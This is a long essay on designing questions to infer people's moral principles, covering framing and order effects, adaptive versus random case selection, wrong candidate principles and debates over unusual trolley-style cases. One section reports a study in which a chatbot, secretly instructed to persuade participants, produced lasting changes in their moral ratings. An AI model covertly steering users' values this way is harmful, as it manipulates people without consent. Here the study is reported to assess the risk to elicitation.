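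The form of the question can reverse a judgement. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people in total. They compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated each action separately, but as better when they evaluated both together. People may find the number saved more meaningful when they can compare it with another number.

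Landy and colleagues found further reversals with a matching task, in which people typically supply the number that would make two options equal. People's answers favored direct killing to save many people more often in matching than when they chose between the actions or rated them. The reversals also appeared when the same people did both tasks. A questioner who only asks for choices could therefore find more followers of "save the greater number" than one who asks for separate ratings. However, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) found in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* that people judged the switch and footbridge cases more consistently when they considered both at the same time, which is an advantage of showing cases together.

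### How unreliable does this make the answers?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that framing effects, including order effects, make moral intuitions too unreliable to be justified without further support. Demaree-Cotton replies that this depends on how large the effects are. In one study, people read two versions of a case in which a man selling his car lies about a defect, once to a friend and once to a stranger. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. She calculates that the order decided the answer for 22% of people and that the other 78% would have given the same answer either way.

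Across the 30 significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's table, an average of 80% of people would have given the same answer whichever version they saw. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too much unreliability was a 45% chance of error, so she concludes that he hasn't shown that moral intuitions are generally unjustified. She also expects smaller effects on everyday questions, since the experiments mostly used strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views.

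Her argument answers general scepticism well, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing separating cases, which are often strange dilemmas themselves. She also left out studies that asked people what to choose instead of what was morally right, though many adaptive programs ask people to choose. By her method, only 53% of philosophers would keep the same answer in the disease and nuclear scenarios.

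The 80% figure is also an upper limit, because Demaree-Cotton's calculation assumes that nobody moves against the general trend. If 60% of one group says yes to one wording and 40% of another group says yes to the other, the wording affects at least 20% of people. But it could affect everyone, if each person would give opposite answers to the two wordings.

To find out, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect, arguing that comparisons between groups can't accurately show how widespread the effects are. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some, but not all, moral judgements. Such a study also needs to repeat some cases unchanged for comparison, because people reverse some of their answers even when the wording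 hardly changes.

Suppose the wording decides 20% of answers, and for each of those, only one of two wordings gets an answer that reflects the person's own view. If a program picks the wording at random, about 10% of answers will be wrong for this reason, and the program can treat these errors much like slips. A fixed wording could instead bias the answers consistently.

### When a chatbot asks the questions

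A language model that asks the questions can also influence people by commenting on their answers. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, show how far this influence can go when a chatbot is instructed to persuade people to change their ratings. The researchers didn't tell the participants about this instruction.

Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the acts with the persuasive chatbot and four with another that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for a lower rating if someone's rating was above five and for a higher one if it was below five. Forty-seven of the participants rated the acts again about two weeks later.

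| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter rating | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient rating | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Kept to non-moral topics | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Some of this movement could have happened without persuasion, because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time and the chatbot always argued towards the middle. The control ratings don't rule this out because they started near the middle on average, but Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses do.

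Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it convincing. The changes also lasted, which is more worrying for a questioner because the new ratings would have looked like settled opinions to anyone who asked the same question again two weeks later.

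None of this shows that neutral questions change people's views, and GPT-4's questions in the bread experiment didn't seem to. A chatbot is more likely to change someone's views if it argues against an answer to see whether the person will stick to it, or says that the answer doesn't fit an earlier one.

### Learning or being pushed?

The order or wording of cases can change someone's answer without distorting it. After reading the footbridge case, someone might notice that flipping the switch also kills a man who was in no danger. If they regard that as a reason, they have learned something about their own view. Their answer is distorted if the change comes from something they would reject as a reason, such as which case came first.

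Horne and Livengood, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish updating effects, in which people answer as they go along and may learn from each case, from true ordering effects, which remain after people have seen all the cases. They argue that order effects alone don't show that intuitive judgements are unreliable. The ratings of Switch in the 2015 experiment could reflect either effect, because nobody rated a case again after reading the other one.

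Shuffling the order across people would help to show whether they are learning from the cases or the order is affecting their answers. An adaptive program can't shuffle everything, but it can draw the first case at random from several with high scores. The researchers can also take the cases from one person's session and give them to other people in random orders. If people are learning from the cases, those who read the same set should reach similar views by the end, whatever the order. If the order is affecting their answers, the groups will still differ. An experiment would need about 150 people per order to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the 2012 study, between 62% and 46%.

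Shuffling the cases measures order effects only across a group. To check whether a particular person is affected, the program can repeat the first few cases at the end. Random slips should change answers in both directions, whereas the influence of the cases in between should move them mostly one way. A comparison group that answers unrelated cases in between would show how much answers change without that influence. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence about order effects than a changed one, because the person may remember what they said. If a person changes an answer and stands by the new one, the program should drop the old verdict and work out again which principles still fit the verdicts.

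Neutral wording reduces the pressure on people's answers. A case can state how many people live and how many die under each choice: if she flips the switch, one person dies and five live, and if she doesn't, five die and one lives. It should also give exact numbers, such as "exactly 200 will be saved", since some readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. A chatbot should use fixed text, avoid commenting on answers, and not reveal which principle seems to fit them. Where no wording is clearly neutral, the program can choose between two versions at random and check whether the results differ.

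Asking people for their reasons is useful, but the answers are easy to misread. Schwitzgebel interprets the 2012 results as showing that philosophers were skilled at finding principles to justify verdicts that the order had influenced, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove that someone has learned anything. A better test is whether the person applies the same reason to a new case. If they now reject flipping the switch because it kills someone who was in no danger, the questioner can wait a day and then describe a flood in which opening a gate would save five people but drown one who was safe. Someone who has learned that this reason matters to them should object to opening the gate even without the footbridge case to prompt them.

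## When does choosing cases do worse than asking at random?

An adaptive program uses its assumptions about the candidate principles and the error rate both to interpret each answer and to choose the next case. If the cases are random, wrong assumptions can still spoil the interpretation of the answers, but they don't affect which cases the person sees. Wrong assumptions can therefore do more harm to adaptive questioning than to random questioning.

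### Simulated people who break the assumptions

In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues measured how much worse choosing cases does than asking at random. Each simulated person had a random weight between −1 and 1 for every patient feature and chose the patient with the higher weighted total from each pair. The patients had 3 to 15 features, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and the person answered 5 to 50 questions. A program estimated the weights from the answers, and the researchers tested its predictions on 1,000 new pairs. They averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each setting.

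The researchers compared random questions with two adaptive methods. The boundary method picks the pair closest to a tie, and the Bayesian method picks the pair with the highest BALD score, a measure of information. Both methods chose from 1,000 new pairs before each question. The researchers then violated one assumption at a time.

| What the simulated person did | Adaptive methods compared with random questions |
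|---|---|
| Kept the same weights and made no errors | Both better |
| Changed weights partway, 5 features | Bayesian method often ahead again within 20 questions; boundary method slower |
| Changed weights after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both often similar or worse |
| Used if-then rules, few features | Both similar or worse |
| Used if-then rules, many features | Bayesian method slightly better |
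| Let a few of many features affect each other's importance | Both better |
| Used features that the program couldn't see | Advantage shrank as the number of missing features grew |
| Made errors, mostly on close calls | Bayesian method better even with large errors; boundary method only with small ones |
| Had weights that fluctuated from question to question | Both about the same, except when the fluctuations were very small |

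Some people changed their view by dropping every feature except their most important one, some by starting with one feature and later considering the rest, and others by switching to entirely new weights. When people with ten features changed late, the adaptive methods often failed to regain their lead before the questions ran out. But both methods recovered well when people kept their four most important features and dropped the others, so a modest change of view harms their performance much less.

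An if-then rule might give priority to any patient over 50, whatever their exact age. The program could fit only weighted sums, so it could not have learned such a rule from any number of questions. Missing features caused a similar problem.

In both of the last two rows, the person sometimes gives an unexpected answer, but the results differ, probably because the questioner can reduce only one of the two kinds of error. Suppose one patient's score is 2 points higher than the other's, and random errors with a standard deviation of 2 affect the comparison. The person will pick the lower-scoring patient 16% of the time. Doubling every difference between the patients raises the gap to 4 points and cuts the error rate to 2%. But if the errors come from fluctuations in the person's weights, doubling the differences also doubles the effect of the fluctuations, and the error rate stays at 16%.

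These simulations show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. The repeated kidney surveys suggest that some people's priorities drift over two weeks, but a single session may last only a few minutes. The simulated patients' features also seem to have been unrelated to one another, so random pairs would have told different weightings apart more often than pairs of real patients would.

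### A wrong conclusion at 182 to 1

*Misspecification* means that none of the candidate principles is correct. Suppose a person gives a kidney to whichever patient would gain more life-years, unless the other patient has waited more than five years longer. The program considers only two principles, "most life-years" and "longest wait". It starts by treating them as equally likely and assumes an error rate of 15%.

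The candidates disagree whenever one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer. A program that looks only at which patient each principle picks will score a waiting gap of one year as highly as a gap of ten. Say it asks about gaps of one, two and three years, and the person chooses the patient with more life-years each time. The odds in favour of "most life-years" are then

(0.85 / 0.15)³ = 182 to 1,

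or 99.5% confidence. Yet this principle gives the wrong verdict in every separating case where the gap exceeds five years.

A program that selects clear cases could make the opposite mistake. It would pick cases with large differences in both features, the person would choose the longer wait three times, and the odds would be 182 to 1 in favour of "longest wait".

Now suppose that 30% of separating cases have a gap of more than five years, and the program draws 20 separating cases at random. If the person really does make errors 15% of the time, a typical result would be:

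| Gap in waiting time | Cases | Chose more life-years | Chose longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or less | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| More than five years | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 7 |

"Most life-years" leads by six answers, so the odds in its favour are now about 33,000 to 1. Random questions have made the odds even more lopsided, because the program only compares the listed principles with each other and doesn't check whether any of them fits well.

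The random sample is still more useful. It selects the better of the two candidates, since "most life-years" matches the person's own rule in 70% of separating cases and "longest wait" in only 30%. It also contains two clues that the three chosen cases lack. The first is the number of contradictions, which shows that something is wrong. Someone who followed "most life-years" with a 15% error rate would contradict it seven or more times in 20 cases only about 2% of the time. The second is that five of the seven contradictions come from cases with large gaps, which suggests what the missing principle might be.

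### Why unrepresentative cases cause trouble

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) fitted lines and curves to simulated data in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. When the true relationship was a simple curve and the program could fit only straight lines, choosing the most informative points led to worse predictions than choosing points at random. Measuring at the two ends is the best way to fit a straight line, but it gives little information about the middle of a curve. When the program could fit the right kind of curve, or a more flexible one, choosing the most informative points helped it learn faster.

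The harm arose because the chosen points didn't represent the whole range. Reacting to earlier answers can't have caused it, since the best points in this type of problem don't depend on those answers.

The researchers found the same pattern in simulated choices about whether to accept a gamble. Their program assumed that people weigh each outcome by its probability, as in expected utility theory. When the simulated people did this, adaptive questions worked faster than random ones. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat losses differently from gains and distort probabilities, adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones. Golovin and colleagues had found that adaptive questions did better than random ones in similar choices, but their simulated people always followed one of the theories the program considered.

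Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the prediction error into three parts. Let t be the true probability that a person picks patient A, b the probability under the best available principle, and e the probability that the program has estimated. Then

(e − t)² = (b − t)² + (e − b)² + 2(b − t)(e − b).

The first part comes from the limits of the candidate set, so no answers can reduce it. The second comes from not having found the best candidate. The third is positive if these two errors have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs. If t is 0.8, b is 0.7 and e is 0.6, the parts are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, for a total of 0.04. If e is 0.8 instead, the third part is −0.02 and the total is 0, because the errors cancel out. The researchers average these quantities over the cases that the program will have to predict, so the choice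 of questions affects the last two parts.

They tested a score that favours informative cases but also rewards those that make the whole set more representative:

score(x) = EIG(x) · (1 − λ · D₁ / D₀).

D₀ measures how much the cases asked so far differ from ordinary ones, D₁ is the same measure after adding case x, and λ sets how much weight this difference gets in the score. In the curve-fitting test, choosing cases by this score led to better predictions than choosing them by information gain alone or at random. Adding a term that favors cases likely to make the two errors cancel improved the predictions further.

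That three-part score also gave the best predictions in two other simulations, one about locating the source of a signal and one about how the body processes a drug. Yet the cases it chose there were less representative than those chosen by any other method, so being representative isn't the only thing that matters. None of these simulations involved moral judgements, though.

### Separating two wrong models

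Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, came closer to testing separating cases. They generated data from four established models of how people think, and a program tried to predict the data with simpler statistical models. One strategy for choosing experiments picked those on which the predictions of two simpler models differed most. Each run started with ten experiments and added ten more in each of 50 rounds.

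This strategy did significantly worse than random selection at predicting how people sort objects into categories. It also did worse on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. The researchers think most strategies that relied on a model did badly because they covered too narrow a range of experiments. For choices between lotteries, however, looking for experiments that the current model would predict badly worked better than random selection.

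Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes a similar simulation by Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman. Simulated scientists who collected data at random developed better theories than those who tried to confirm a theory, refute one, or settle a disagreement between two. The scientists who used theories to choose experiments also rated their own theories highly even when the theories were wrong, because their narrow data seldom conflicted with those theories. Dubova cautions that it is too early for real scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

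Both studies measured how well a model predicts results across all possible experiments. Finding out which of two principles a person follows is a narrower goal, and cases that separate the two serve it well if one principle is right. If both are wrong, it is more useful to know how well each predicts the person's verdicts, which requires a broader set of cases.

Choosing cases can also waste effort when random cases are already informative. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained language models on pairs of their own answers, with another model marking the better answer in each pair. Selecting the pairs brought little or no improvement over random pairs and made each training cycle about 20 times as long. Selection did help one small model by preventing the severe damage that random pairs sometimes did to its general abilities. The researchers tested only one selection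 method, which didn't look for disagreement between rival hypotheses.

### Old answers may not suit new candidates

Adaptively chosen cases can be poor tests of a principle that someone thinks of later. Suppose a program chooses cases to compare "most life-years" with "longest wait", and gives both patients the same number of dependants in every case. If the questioner later adds "most dependants", the old answers can't count for or against it, because that principle gives each patient an even chance in all of those cases. Random cases would have varied the number of dependants and provided some evidence.

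*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested this with programs that classify text. One program chose which examples people should label, and a different program learned from them. The table shows how often one neural network was right for each way of obtaining its examples.

| Source of the examples | Objective or subjective sentence? | Positive or negative film review? |
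|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.7% | 67.2% |
| The network's own choices | 87.6% | 67.0% |
| Choices by a support vector machine | 86.3% | 65.1% |
| Choices by another type of neural network | 85.8% | 65.8% |

Examples chosen by another program were worse than random ones in all four comparisons, though the differences are small. But when the task was to find names of people and places in a text, examples chosen by another program were at least as good as random ones. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, a 2023 study of more recent language models, also found that chosen examples helped a second model only in some cases. They helped more when the two models would have chosen similar examples.

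Answers to adaptively chosen cases can also misrepresent how someone usually judges. Suppose cases with large waiting gaps make up 30% of ordinary cases but only 5% of those asked. A questioner can correct for this by giving each answer about a large gap about eight times the weight of any other answer. But the estimate then depends heavily on a few answers, and the correction can't help if the program never asked about a large gap.

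### Which random cases should the program add?

Sloman and colleagues recommend adding some exploratory questions but didn't test this. The best direct evidence is the success of Tang and colleagues' score, which makes the chosen cases more representative without drawing them at random.

A program could draw its extra questions from ordinary cases, from all possible combinations of features, or only from separating cases. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing theories one experiment at a time is an inefficient way to build knowledge in the social sciences, because the separate findings seldom fit together. It proposes that researchers instead map the space of possible experiments and sample from all of it. For kidney allocation, this would mean listing the relevant features and drawing patients from the full range of combinations.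 But the questioner still has to decide which features to list, and the program won't vary any that are left out, however well it covers the others.

In *Representative design*, Holleman, Dhami and colleagues recommend sampling situations as they occur in the real world instead of deliberately selecting them. This would show how well a principle predicts ordinary verdicts, but the rival principles may give different verdicts in only a few ordinary cases.

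A practical compromise is to draw the extra questions at random from the separating cases, regardless of score. In the example above, five such cases have an 83% chance of including at least one with a large waiting gap, and ten have a 97% chance. If an answer is unexpected, the program should ask about more cases like that one, since a single unexpected answer could be a slip.

The questioner should also set aside some random cases to test the final principle. In the example, "most life-years" would predict only 64% of the person's answers to separating cases, while the correct principle would predict 85%, the most that a 15% error rate allows. With 20 test cases, one person's measured figure could easily be off by 20 percentage points, but an average over 100 people would be much more precise. Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting random answers uses up some of the savings that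 adaptive questioning is meant to provide. In a large study, one group could answer only random questions so that the other participants wouldn't need to answer any.

### Leaving room for an unlisted principle

Another option is to add a candidate called "none of these", which gives each answer a probability of 50%. Suppose it starts with a probability of 10%, and "most life-years" and "longest wait" start with 45% each. After three answers in favour of life-years, "none of these" falls to 4%, so it doesn't prevent the mistake with small gaps. After the 20 random cases, it rises to about 51%. So the extra candidate helps only if the program asks questions that can reveal a poor fit.

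Including "none of these" can also change which questions are worth asking. At the start, a case on which both named principles agree provides 0.04 bits of information, because an unexpected answer would suggest that neither is right. Without "none of these", such a case would provide no information. A case on which the two principles disagree provides 0.35 bits, so the program will still prefer those cases until it has nearly ruled out one of the principles.

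None of the studies described here tested this method with people. The fairness study reported participants who matched no principle, but it identified them by a cut-off and didn't give "none of these" its own probability.

Assuming a higher error rate is a simpler precaution. At 30%, three answers in favour of life-years give odds of 13 to 1 instead of 182 to 1. In Sloman and colleagues' simulations, assuming more noise than there really was reduced the harm from choosing cases, and in the curve-fitting tests it removed nearly all of it. But the program then needs more answers to reach a conclusion, even when its candidates are right.

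Statisticians are also developing methods that build this caution into the calculations. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual probability of each answer with a different measure of fit, which can make the conclusions less sensitive to a wrong model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats choosing an experiment as preparing for the worst case. If the right principle is not among the candidates, neither method supplies it.

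### Using failed predictions to find new principles

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, give the best evidence that failed predictions can lead to better principles. They used the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should save. They analysed 15 million of these, in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

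Their first model gave a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. It also included two rules, one against swerving and one against saving people who were crossing illegally. A neural network with no built-in principles predicted the decisions slightly better, so the simple model had to be missing something.

In a large data set, many of the model's biggest errors come from noise. In the case with the biggest error, 99.4% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. So instead of examining the model's biggest errors, the researchers looked for cases where the simple model disagreed with the neural network, which was less affected by such noise.

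These cases showed that the simple model would sometimes kill a person crossing illegally to save an animal crossing legally, whereas most participants saved the person. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, along with five similar comparisons, such as young against old. They then repeated the process three more times.

| Model | Correct predictions on new data |
|---|---|
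| The two rules only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, with six added comparisons | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The improvement was only 1.2 percentage points, but it closed the gap with the neural network, and the final model was still interpretable. The researchers also tested three of their discoveries in new, preregistered experiments. In one, participants chose between saving a person and saving a dog, and they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. In another, participants were more lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone than towards children who did so with an adult. Most of the detailed predictions about this effect held, as did all of those in the third experiment.

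This method needs far more answers than one person can give, and it describes what a crowd tends to choose. With one person, a questioner can look for what the unexpected answers have in common. Most of the unexpected answers in the 20 random kidney cases involved a large gap in waiting time. The rule "most life-years, unless the gap exceeds five years" fits 17 of the 20 answers, while "most life-years" fits 13, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the new rule. These odds are too high, because the questioner designed the rule to fit those answers. New cases with gaps just below and just above five years would be a fairer test.

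The questioner can also start with a broader candidate set. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weighted sums with if-then rules, and allowing features to affect each other's importance. They didn't test this, but Sloman and colleagues' result for overly flexible curves suggests that including too many possibilities is safer than including too few. But a larger set takes more answers to narrow down and makes the best question harder to calculate.

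### Old answers and undecided people

If a person's view may have changed, the program can ignore the first few answers or give older answers less weight. Suppose an answer's weight halves every ten questions. Someone who favours life-years 20 times and then waiting time 10 times will have weighted totals of 7.5 for waiting time and 5.6 for life-years. With equal weights, life-years would lead 20 to 10. But if the person's view hasn't changed, ignoring or discounting early answers discards good evidence. With the halving in this example, the total weight never exceeds that of about 15 new answers, however many questions the program asks.

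Keswani and colleagues proposed both of these remedies but didn't test them. They also note that most remedies require knowing in advance what kind of problem to expect. Fitting the early and late answers separately, as in the transplant example, keeps all of them.

If people can decline to choose, the program should record "I can't decide" as a third answer, because it may be evidence about the person's principle. In case 2 of the kidney example, suppose 5% of people who follow "most life-years" would decline to choose, compared with 40% of those for whom the two features balance exactly. Declining would then favour the second explanation by 8 to 1. However, some people might decline just to avoid difficult questions. None of the experiments described here tested whether offering this option makes adaptive questioning more accurate.

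## Should answers to unusual cases decide between principles?

The answer depends on what the verdicts are for. A hospital that wants its kidney allocation to reflect local opinion has the descriptive aim of finding the principle that best fits how people judge. Foot and Thomson had the normative aim of finding the principle people ought to accept.

For the descriptive aim, even a prejudiced verdict is good evidence. Suppose someone picks the younger patient in 98% of the cases that set youth against waiting time. Each of these answers multiplies by 49 the odds that the person judges by "youngest first" rather than "longest wait". For the normative aim, an answer is an error if it differs from what is right, even if it fits the person's own principle. Anyone who thinks that such verdicts are right 60% of the time should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.5. Repeating the case won't help,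 because the same bias will affect each answer.

Instability limits how often verdicts can be right. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. In their gas dilemma, 20% of people reversed their answer within about a week, so at least 10% of all the answers were wrong, whichever answer is right. Even if nobody had changed their answer, all the answers could still have been wrong.

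Which cases matter also depends on the aim. The hospital needs a description that works for actual patients, so it doesn't matter if the description fails for a patient who would live another 500 years. But as Kauppinen notes in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, which defends far-fetched cases, basic moral truths presumably hold in every possible world. If so, even a case that couldn't happen in our world can count against a basic principle.

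### Is judgement worst where principles disagree?

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks people judge badly in exactly the cases philosophers use to tell theories apart. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, he reviews experiments in which verdicts on philosophical cases varied with how the case was presented or with people's backgrounds. These effects are rarely very large, but he argues that they can add up, and that very few cases seem immune to them. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know that people's verdicts on it are reliable.

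Machery is no sceptic about everyday morality. He thinks people are pretty good at telling right from wrong in usual circumstances, and that they also judge reliably about situations in newspapers and novels. To explain why philosophical cases are different, he suggests that they have "disturbing properties". They are unusual, they pull apart features that normally go together, and they mix the facts that matter with incidental details of the story. (In a trolley case, Kauppinen explains, the trolley itself is incidental. What matters is that something will certainly kill people unless an agent redirects it.)

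Separating cases most often pull apart features that usually occur together. Someone who has only met patients whose remaining years fall steadily with age may have learned to favour the young without ever deciding whether youth or life-years mattered. Case 3, in which a 30-year-old would gain only ten years, forces that decision, and their experience has not prepared them for it. According to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017), Machery thinks this is no accident, because theories that agree about everyday cases differ only in cases unlike everyday life, and that unlikeness makes the verdicts unreliable.

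Suspending judgement altogether may be too strong a response, because a verdict that is right slightly more often than chance still carries a little information. If two principles are equally likely, a verdict with a 60% chance of being right provides 0.03 bits about which one is correct, compared with 0.53 bits for a verdict with a 90% chance. One reliable verdict on a realistic case therefore provides as much information as about eighteen weak verdicts on unusual cases, or more than eighteen if the unusual cases all mislead people in the same way.

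Machery also argues from disagreement. If two people give different verdicts and neither is better placed to judge, he thinks both should suspend judgement. If they instead mean different things by "right", neither has grounds for studying the property they happen to have in mind and ignoring the other's. This dilemma is a much bigger problem for the normative aim than for the descriptive one, since a questioner who wants to describe two people can keep a version space for each.

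### How unusual does a separating case have to be?

*Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, a critique of Machery, denies that a case's unusualness makes judgments about it unreliable. Rare events can be easy to judge. Hardly anyone has met a case in which a woman promises to feed her neighbour's eleven tortoises during an eclipse and then can't be bothered, but nobody will struggle to judge it.

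Many cases that separate rival principles are not rare. If "most life-years" and "youngest first" agree on 90% of ordinary pairs of patients, a hospital that makes 1,000 such choices will meet about 100 cases where they disagree. A questioner can use those cases before inventing any, and can then check whether invented cases give the same result. If 80% of people favour life-years in the real cases but only 40% do in the invented ones, the invented cases are a poor guide to how people judge actual patients.

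Other rival principles give different verdicts only in strange situations, which is why Foot had to stipulate that a death was certain either way. Machery's objection is much stronger for these principles than for the kidney principles.

Defenders of strange cases often compare them to controlled experiments. Kauppinen argues that to find out which features make a moral difference, we have to compare cases that differ in one potentially relevant way and are otherwise as similar as possible. A vacuum is an unusual setting too, and a physicist can time a falling feather in one because the clock still works. In moral cases, people's judgement takes the place of the clock, but Machery objects that it stops working properly when the cases are strange. People also can't easily learn to correct it. Kauppinen reports Jonathan Weinberg's point that experts in other fields get clear and immediate feedback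 on their mistakes, while philosophers get none on their verdicts about cases.

Many well-known cases are also badly controlled. *Revisiting External Validity*, which reports four studies of trolley problems, found that the variants usually differ in several ways at once. In the footbridge case, unlike the switch case, the agent touches the victim, stands next to him and uses him as a means. Dropping him through a trapdoor from a distance removes the first two differences, so it's a better comparison. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) argue that if researchers want a general theory of how people judge, their cases must also engage the same psychological processes as everyday situations. Better control can't ensure that they do, and if they don't, a principle that fits the verdicts perfectly may describe only how people respond to puzzles.

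Frances Kamm defends the use of unusual cases in an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*. She accepts that verdicts on cases may be wrong and need reasons to support them. She invents many variations because they keep her from settling too early on a principle that is too general.

In one of Kamm's examples, an organ could save either a doctor or a janitor. The doctor would go on to save five other people, but Kamm judged that this shouldn't give the doctor priority. That judgment seems to support a ban on treating people merely as means. She then imagined that she had several organs to give out but was too weak to cross a river. One organ could save either A or B, who were on her side, and the rest could save five people on the far side. Only B would be strong enough after the transplant to carry them across. This time, Kamm thought it permissible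 to choose B for being useful. Her explanation is that B helps to distribute the resource she has to give out, whereas the doctor is useful to people who need something else. Someone who had asked her only about the doctor and the janitor would have credited her with a much simpler principle.

Kamm also says that she has no considered judgement about a case until she has pictured it, down to which way the side track runs. Kauppinen similarly argues that experiments that present cases out of context may underestimate philosophers' expertise, because philosophers normally consider a case alongside others, with a theoretical question in mind, and often revise their first verdict after criticism. Even if that's right, it gives little support to answers from ordinary surveys. In the repeated kidney study, participants spent about ten seconds on the pair that divided them most evenly.

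### Did the person believe the case?

A verdict on an unusual case also depends on whether the person accepts the facts as described. In case 3, a 50-year-old would gain 20 years and a 30-year-old would gain ten. Suppose someone who goes only by life-years would normally expect a 30-year-old to gain about 35. They suspect that the doctors are too pessimistic, so they estimate 22.5 years, halfway between ten and 35, and choose the younger patient. The program will classify them as following "youngest first", though they correctly applied "most life-years" to their own estimate.

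The footbridge case has the same weakness, because many people will doubt that one man's body could stop a trolley. Someone who counts only expected deaths would refuse to push him if they thought the push had less than a one in five chance of working.

Kauppinen sees stipulated facts as an advantage. To judge whether a karaoke singer knows the words of a song, a listener has to know the right words and hear what the singer sings. In a thought experiment, the author supplies such facts, which removes some ordinary sources of error. But it removes them only for readers who accept the stipulated facts, and fewer readers will accept them if they are strange.

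A questioner can reduce the problem by explaining a surprising fact, such as by saying that the 30-year-old also has a serious lung disease. After the verdict, they can ask how many years the person thinks each patient would gain. If the answer differs from the stated figure, the program should work out each principle's verdict from the figure the person believed. In case 3, someone who believed 22.5 years could be following either life-years or youth, and the program would need another case to tell which.

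### Would Rawls have counted these verdicts?

John Rawls wanted moral theory to rest only on considered judgements, his term for verdicts given in conditions that favour good judgement. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he required that the judge feel certain, look carefully into the facts, have nothing to gain, and not reach the verdict by consciously applying a principle. The verdict also had to be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places had decided similar cases the same way.

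The 1951 paper also excludes all hypothetical cases and prefers ones that aren't especially difficult and are likely to arise in ordinary life. That would rule out every trolley case and every patient that a program invents. A questioner could still search a hospital's actual decisions for cases that tell the rival principles apart.

Rawls's stability condition is harder to satisfy, because a separating case can pass only if most competent judges agree about it. If people follow different principles, a case that separates those principles will divide them. The most evenly divided kidney pair would therefore fail, even though participants gave their own usual answer to it 86% of the time. The condition makes sense for someone looking for a shared morality, but it would exclude most of the evidence about how one person differs from another.

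*A Theory of Justice* (1971) is less strict. It sets aside judgements that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain, but it doesn't repeat the ban on hypothetical cases. This version would keep many separating cases, because a case like case 2 is easy for anyone who goes by only one of the features. Foot was similarly confident about the hospital that would release lethal fumes. It would mainly exclude close calls, such as the last few questions of a bisection, and cases like Thomson's loop for the people it makes uneasy.

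However, discarding hesitant answers can distort a description of the population. Suppose 100 people go by life-years, 100 go by waiting time, and 100 combine the two in a way that makes case 2 a tie. If everyone in the first two groups is confident but 90 of the combiners hesitate, dropping hesitant answers leaves 210 people, and the combiners appear to be about 5% of the population instead of a third. If the aim is to describe the population, the program should therefore keep hesitant answers, just as it should keep an "I can't decide".

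### A feature may matter in one case and not in another

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels used such a pair in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and just watches. Their conduct seems equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

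In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) called such reasoning a contrast argument and objected to it. The argument works only if the feature has the same effect in every case, as it would if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions from its features. But features may interact. Many people think one may kill an attacker if that is the only way to survive, just as one may let him fall into a pit he hasn't noticed. Killing is then no harder to justify than letting die, but it doesn't follow that a surgeon may kill a visitor for his organs. *The Significance of Value Additivity* traces the worry to G. E. Moore, who warned in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. A knife and fork, for example, are worth more together than apart.

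Interactions can mislead a questioner who measures a weight in one type of case and uses it in another. Suppose a person multiplies two features, so that each patient's score is

score = life-years gained × (1 + years waited / 10).

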